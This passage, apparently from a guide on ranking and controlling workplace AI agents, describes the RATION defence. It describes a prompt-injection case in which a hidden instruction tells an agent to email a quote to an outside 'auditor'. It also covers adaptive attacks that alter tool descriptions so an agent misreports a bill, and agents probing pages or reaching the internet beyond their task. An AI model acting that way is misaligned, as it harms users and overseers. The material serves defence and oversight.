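The company can measure a reviewer's attention by adding dummy requests that a careful reviewer should reject, with a later step to block the payments. A high approval rate alone is not enough to judge attention, because the reviewer may be careless or the agent may be accurate. The company also needs enough dummies because, as with the test runs, a reviewer who caught 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% in the long run.

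Gartner notes that an agent's advice can anchor people's judgement even when they make the final decision. The recruiter who checks the CV screener's shortlist may look for reasons to agree with it, and won't notice a good applicant who isn't on it. The recruiter should read a random sample of all the CVs before seeing the agent's choices, so that the company can check whether the agent rejected people the recruiter would have shortlisted.

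### Setting limits from past runs

Caps on totals can also apply to actions other than payments. RATION sets these caps separately for each task. All its authors have links to Perplexity, which makes an AI browser agent, so the company has an interest in the results.

Du and colleagues start from the problem that an agent can do harm through steps that are each allowed. For example, a false entry in a log could make an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for every restart, but customers can't use the service. RATION addresses this in four steps:

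1. A model sorts past requests into categories by their goals. For each category, RATION lists the tools that agents used in harmless runs. It also records how many tool calls they made, how many of those changed data or contacted an outside party, and how many tokens they used. The 95th percentile of each quantity becomes a threshold.
2. When a new request arrives, a model chooses the category and extracts any limits in the request itself, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails.
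3. Ordinary software checks every tool call before it runs. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool outside the category's list.
4. If a call would take a running total past its threshold, the software holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises by half, and the agent may propose the call again.

In one example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a quote and send an acknowledgement to a specific address. The request document contains a hidden instruction to email the quote to an outside "auditor" and add that person to the system. RATION blocks the email because the user did not name the recipient. When the attack leads to further actions, the count of changes passes its threshold, and the agent abandons the attacker's task and finishes the user's.

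Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of tasks with prompt injection attacks. They used GPT-5.4 for DTap, the hardest set, and GPT-4.1 for the others.

| Test set | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Attacks that succeed with RATION | Tasks completed under attack without a defence | Tasks completed under attack with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
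| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both a lower attack success rate and a higher completion rate than RATION on any of the four sets. One that restricts the available tools had a lower attack success rate than RATION on DTap, at 11.2%, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack. Without attacks, agents completed about as many tasks with RATION as with no defence.

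Most of the improvement came from the simplest rules, the limits taken from users' requests. On AgentDyn, these cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of allowed tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding thresholds from past runs reduced it to 1.4%. The thresholds also lowered the completion rate under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and on the telecoms part of DTap they did not reduce successful attacks. A company with no records of past runs could therefore still gain a lot from explicit limits, provided its staff state them, because RATION can extract little from a request that says only "deal with this quote".

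The thresholds will also interrupt harmless work. If future runs resemble past ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed each threshold, so between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three. For an agent with 200 daily tasks, that would mean 10 to 30 interruptions a day, which is a burden if a person must handle each one. Setting the thresholds at the 99th percentile would cut this to between two and six. In the tests, the choice of percentile changed attack success by less than one percentage point, so the higher thresholds may weaken security only slightly.

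On the telecoms tasks, RATION used 2.17 million tokens, about a third more than the 1.63 million used by an undefended agent. Progent, a defence that checks each call against a security policy, used 4.29 million. RATION needs extra model calls only before a task starts.

Du and colleagues also tested RATION against attackers who knew how it worked and could try up to 200 times on each task. On the telecoms tasks, attack success rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with another. All the successful attacks altered the descriptions an agent uses to work out how to use its tools. In one, a false rule about rounding made an agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80.00. RATION did not detect this because it checks tool calls, not the agent's final answer. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run reduced both rates to 1.2%. A company that uses outside connectors should therefore approve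 a fixed version of each description and prevent the supplier from changing it unnoticed.

RATION can also help when nobody is attacking. One test measured whether agents that received an ordinary "page not found" error would start probing pages the user had not asked for. Agents without a defence behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs, and agents with RATION never did. But all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one-twelfth, so there may have been as few as 12 runs for each defence. Having no unsafe runs out of 12 is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22%.

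For the example company, RATION would suit the marketing assistant best, because a campaign has a known list of recipients and a predictable number of emails. But one in six attacks still succeeded on DTap, so the assistant would also need narrower access to customer records. The invoice payer's caps should be hard limits, because an agent that keeps trying can raise one of RATION's thresholds from 10 actions to about 34 in three steps. RATION would help the test coder less, because a command line accepts free-form text, which has little structure to check. RATION would miss an unfair shortlist from the CV screener for the same reason it missed the false bill.

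### Monitoring and stopping an agent

Agent logs can be long and repetitive, and agents can act faster than people can follow. The company should therefore choose a few events that clearly matter for each agent. Once the test coder's network is closed, any attempt it makes to connect outside should raise an alarm. For the marketing assistant, a sudden rise in the number of records it reads would be a useful warning sign.

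Software should respond first if harm can happen in seconds. The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and Gartner recommends shutting an agent down when it crosses a threshold. A person can then decide whether to restore its access.

The agent must not be able to alter the record of what it did, so the joint guidance recommends isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to their logs. An opinion article in the Observer compares the risk to the collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995. Nick Leeson hid trading losses of about £827 million while he controlled both the trading operation in Singapore and the office that recorded his trades. Internal auditors had pointed out the weakness a year earlier, but managers did not act on it promptly.

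The company should also practise stopping each agent and time how long it takes. If staff needed 30 minutes to revoke the invoice payer's credentials, the agent could make another 20 payments, worth up to €10,000, so the daily cap would matter as much as the kill switch.

### Controls for the four agents

The table brings the controls together. The last column gives the main risk that would remain after the company had put them in place.

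| Agent | Access to remove | Limits outside the model | Human check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Images and links in the shortlist | The recruiter's software shows plain text only | The recruiter reads a random sample of CVs first | Unfair rejections that the sample misses |
| Marketing assistant | Customer fields it doesn't need, and the general company card | Approved recipients, an hourly limit on records, a restricted card | Approval for customer data going to a new address | A planted instruction produces a harmful email to real customers |
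| Invoice payer | Any ability to accept contract terms | Caps on totals, and only invoices that match an order | Approval for new bank details, near-duplicates and larger sums | Wrong payments of up to €10,000 a day |
| Test coder | The internet connection and stray credentials | A closed network, with software packages from an offline copy | Approval before anyone reopens a connection | The model finds a flaw in the closed environment |

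The test coder should not run until someone has closed its connection and checked that it is closed. The offline copy of software packages matters because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal store that could fetch files from outside.

The marketing assistant may be safer if it is split into two agents. One could read email and web pages but have no access to customer records, and the other could send campaigns but not read anything from strangers. The joint guidance recommends this kind of separation, with strict controls on what passes between agents. The first agent should pass on only fixed choices, such as "unsubscribe" or "wants a brochure", because a free-text summary could carry an attacker's instruction.

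The invoice payer needs the least new work, because its caps are a setting in the payment software. The CV screener's controls also take little work, but its remaining risk falls mostly on applicants. The manager who accepts that risk should consider how a bad shortlist would harm applicants as well as the company.

Khoo and colleagues say that an organisation must add measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Sometimes no affordable measure is enough, and the organisation should then stop using the agent for that task. Zeltser's table helps here because it names the person who answers for the decision. If no one is named, an agent can keep running only because nobody has decided to switch it off.

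### When to rank an agent again

The company need not repeat the whole assessment each time an agent changes. The kind of change determines which parts to redo.

| Change | Why the old rank may be wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may complete a dangerous combination, such as private data and a way to send it out | The access map, including combinations |
| New credential | It may open systems the task does not need | Attempts at actions that ought to fail |
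| New model or harness | The agent may be more capable, or less likely to keep to its task | Tests of competence, prompt injection and scope |
| New data source | It may contain sensitive records or text from strangers | The data entry in the inventory and the prompt injection tests |
| New connected agent | It may pass on false instructions or provide indirect access | The access map for the whole group |
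| New purpose | The same mistake may do more harm or bring legal duties | The review of deployment context |

Limits based on past runs may also be wrong after the model changes, because the new model may use more or fewer tool calls for the same work. The old limits could then interrupt it constantly or miss an attack.

These triggers work only if somebody finds out about the change. The joint guidance recommends keeping a trusted register of agents and their keys, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't registered. The company could go further and have its identity system refuse a new credential until the owner has updated the inventory. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The guidance also advises recording any permission for one agent to pass tasks to another and giving that permission an expiry date.

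Some changes, such as the discovery of a new kind of attack, happen outside the company, so each rank should also expire. Zeltser puts an expiry date in every row of his table. Three months might suit the test coder, because models' hacking abilities are improving quickly, while a year might be enough for the CV screener if nothing about it changes.

A new assessment can also justify fewer controls. The joint guidance recommends introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as evidence accumulates and less after failures. If the invoice payer handled several hundred varied invoices without a mistake, the company might reasonably raise its daily cap.

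### Pressure from governments, banks and insurers

Outside organisations are also starting to influence how strictly companies control their agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cyber agency CISA released the joint guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies (CISA, 2026). It advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than any of the tier schemes. Read literally, this advice would rule out the CV screener, which handles personal data, and probably the marketing assistant and the invoice payer too. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it should be able to explain which controls make up for the extra risk.

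Several US banks have restricted agents that log in with a customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists the changes announced in mid-October:

| Bank | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They may not log in to customer accounts | Share read-only data through approved services |
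| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Wait for connections that will let agents read but not move money |
| Citigroup | They may not log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data through approved services |
| Wells Fargo | Customers may use them at their own risk, under terms effective 24 November | Use an agent, with the bank treating its transactions as authorised |

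The first three policies are based on permission, because they allow reading and forbid payments no matter how capable or reliable the agent is. This is crude but understandable, since a bank cannot distinguish an agent from its customer if both use the same password, so it can't apply a finer ranking.

There is little evidence of harm so far. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that some agents attempted actions that seemed to go beyond their instructions, but finds no confirmed cases of customers losing money. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), agents could move idle cash into accounts with better interest rates. One economist estimates that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo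 $47 billion a year.

The restrictions mostly concern consumer accounts, but the example company should check its own contract. If the invoice payer logs in to the bank's website with an employee's login, the bank might block it partway through a batch or hold the company responsible for every payment it makes. A payment channel the bank designed for business software would avoid the shared password and might also let the bank enforce the caps.

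On 19 November 2026, Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help banks distinguish between agents. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that the protocol would give a bank information on the agent's identity, the person it represents, its authority and mandate, and its origins and reliability. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and provide a secure channel for it. Chia said that agents with more discretion and greater impact need stronger controls, which is also the principle behind risk tiers.

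MAS also plans a trial in which companies set their agents' mandates and banks decide the terms for accepting each instruction. Until the safeguards exist, Chia advises people not to give agents their bank passwords.

An agent with a known identity could still obey a false invoice, so banks would still have to check individual payments. MLex's *Singapore sets AI agent safeguards for banks, financial-services firms* (2026) describes an industry framework, also supported by MAS, whose checkpoints validate an agent's action before it happens. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released an open-source version for firms to experiment with.

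Insurers could add a financial incentive. The Observer article describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft helped to develop. Independent auditors check whether a company meets the standard, and insurers base coverage on it. The article predicts that it will work as cyber insurance did, when insurers required a second login step and companies adopted it to stay insured. This is a reasonable hope, but the article offers no evidence that AIUC-1 reduces losses, and it acknowledges that companies have reasons to underreport incidents and prefer weak standards. An audit would be most useful to the example company if it tested the agents and credentials themselves, since a review of written policies alone would have accepted the label on the test environment.

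### Whether strict tiers drive staff to unapproved agents

Gartner warns that strict controls can backfire. If a simple agent needs weeks of review, an employee may connect an unapproved one to a personal account, and the company won't know what that agent can access. Informal use is already common, even among security specialists. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 39% of organisations said they used AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

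The objection is strongest against a scheme that puts nearly every agent in its top tier. Under the TrustX framework, the CV screener and the test coder would both need outside validation and continuous monitoring. Liu and colleagues expect early warnings to bring long-term benefits, but these may not persuade an employee with a deadline next week.

Many effective controls don't slow the work. The marketing assistant can write the same emails without access to customers' bank details, and the invoice payer can pay ordinary bills just as quickly under a daily cap. The RATION tests support this, although only on benchmarks. The defence with the tightest tool restrictions cut completed tasks by more than half, while RATION blocked most attacks without reducing the completion rate under attack.

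The approval process should also be quick for agents that can do little harm. The company could promise a decision within two days for any agent that reads only non-sensitive data and has no way to send it out. It could also promise not to punish staff who register agents they have already built. Its network logs and bills could be used to count unregistered agents before and after the new rules take effect. If the number rises, approval is probably too slow or the rules too strict.
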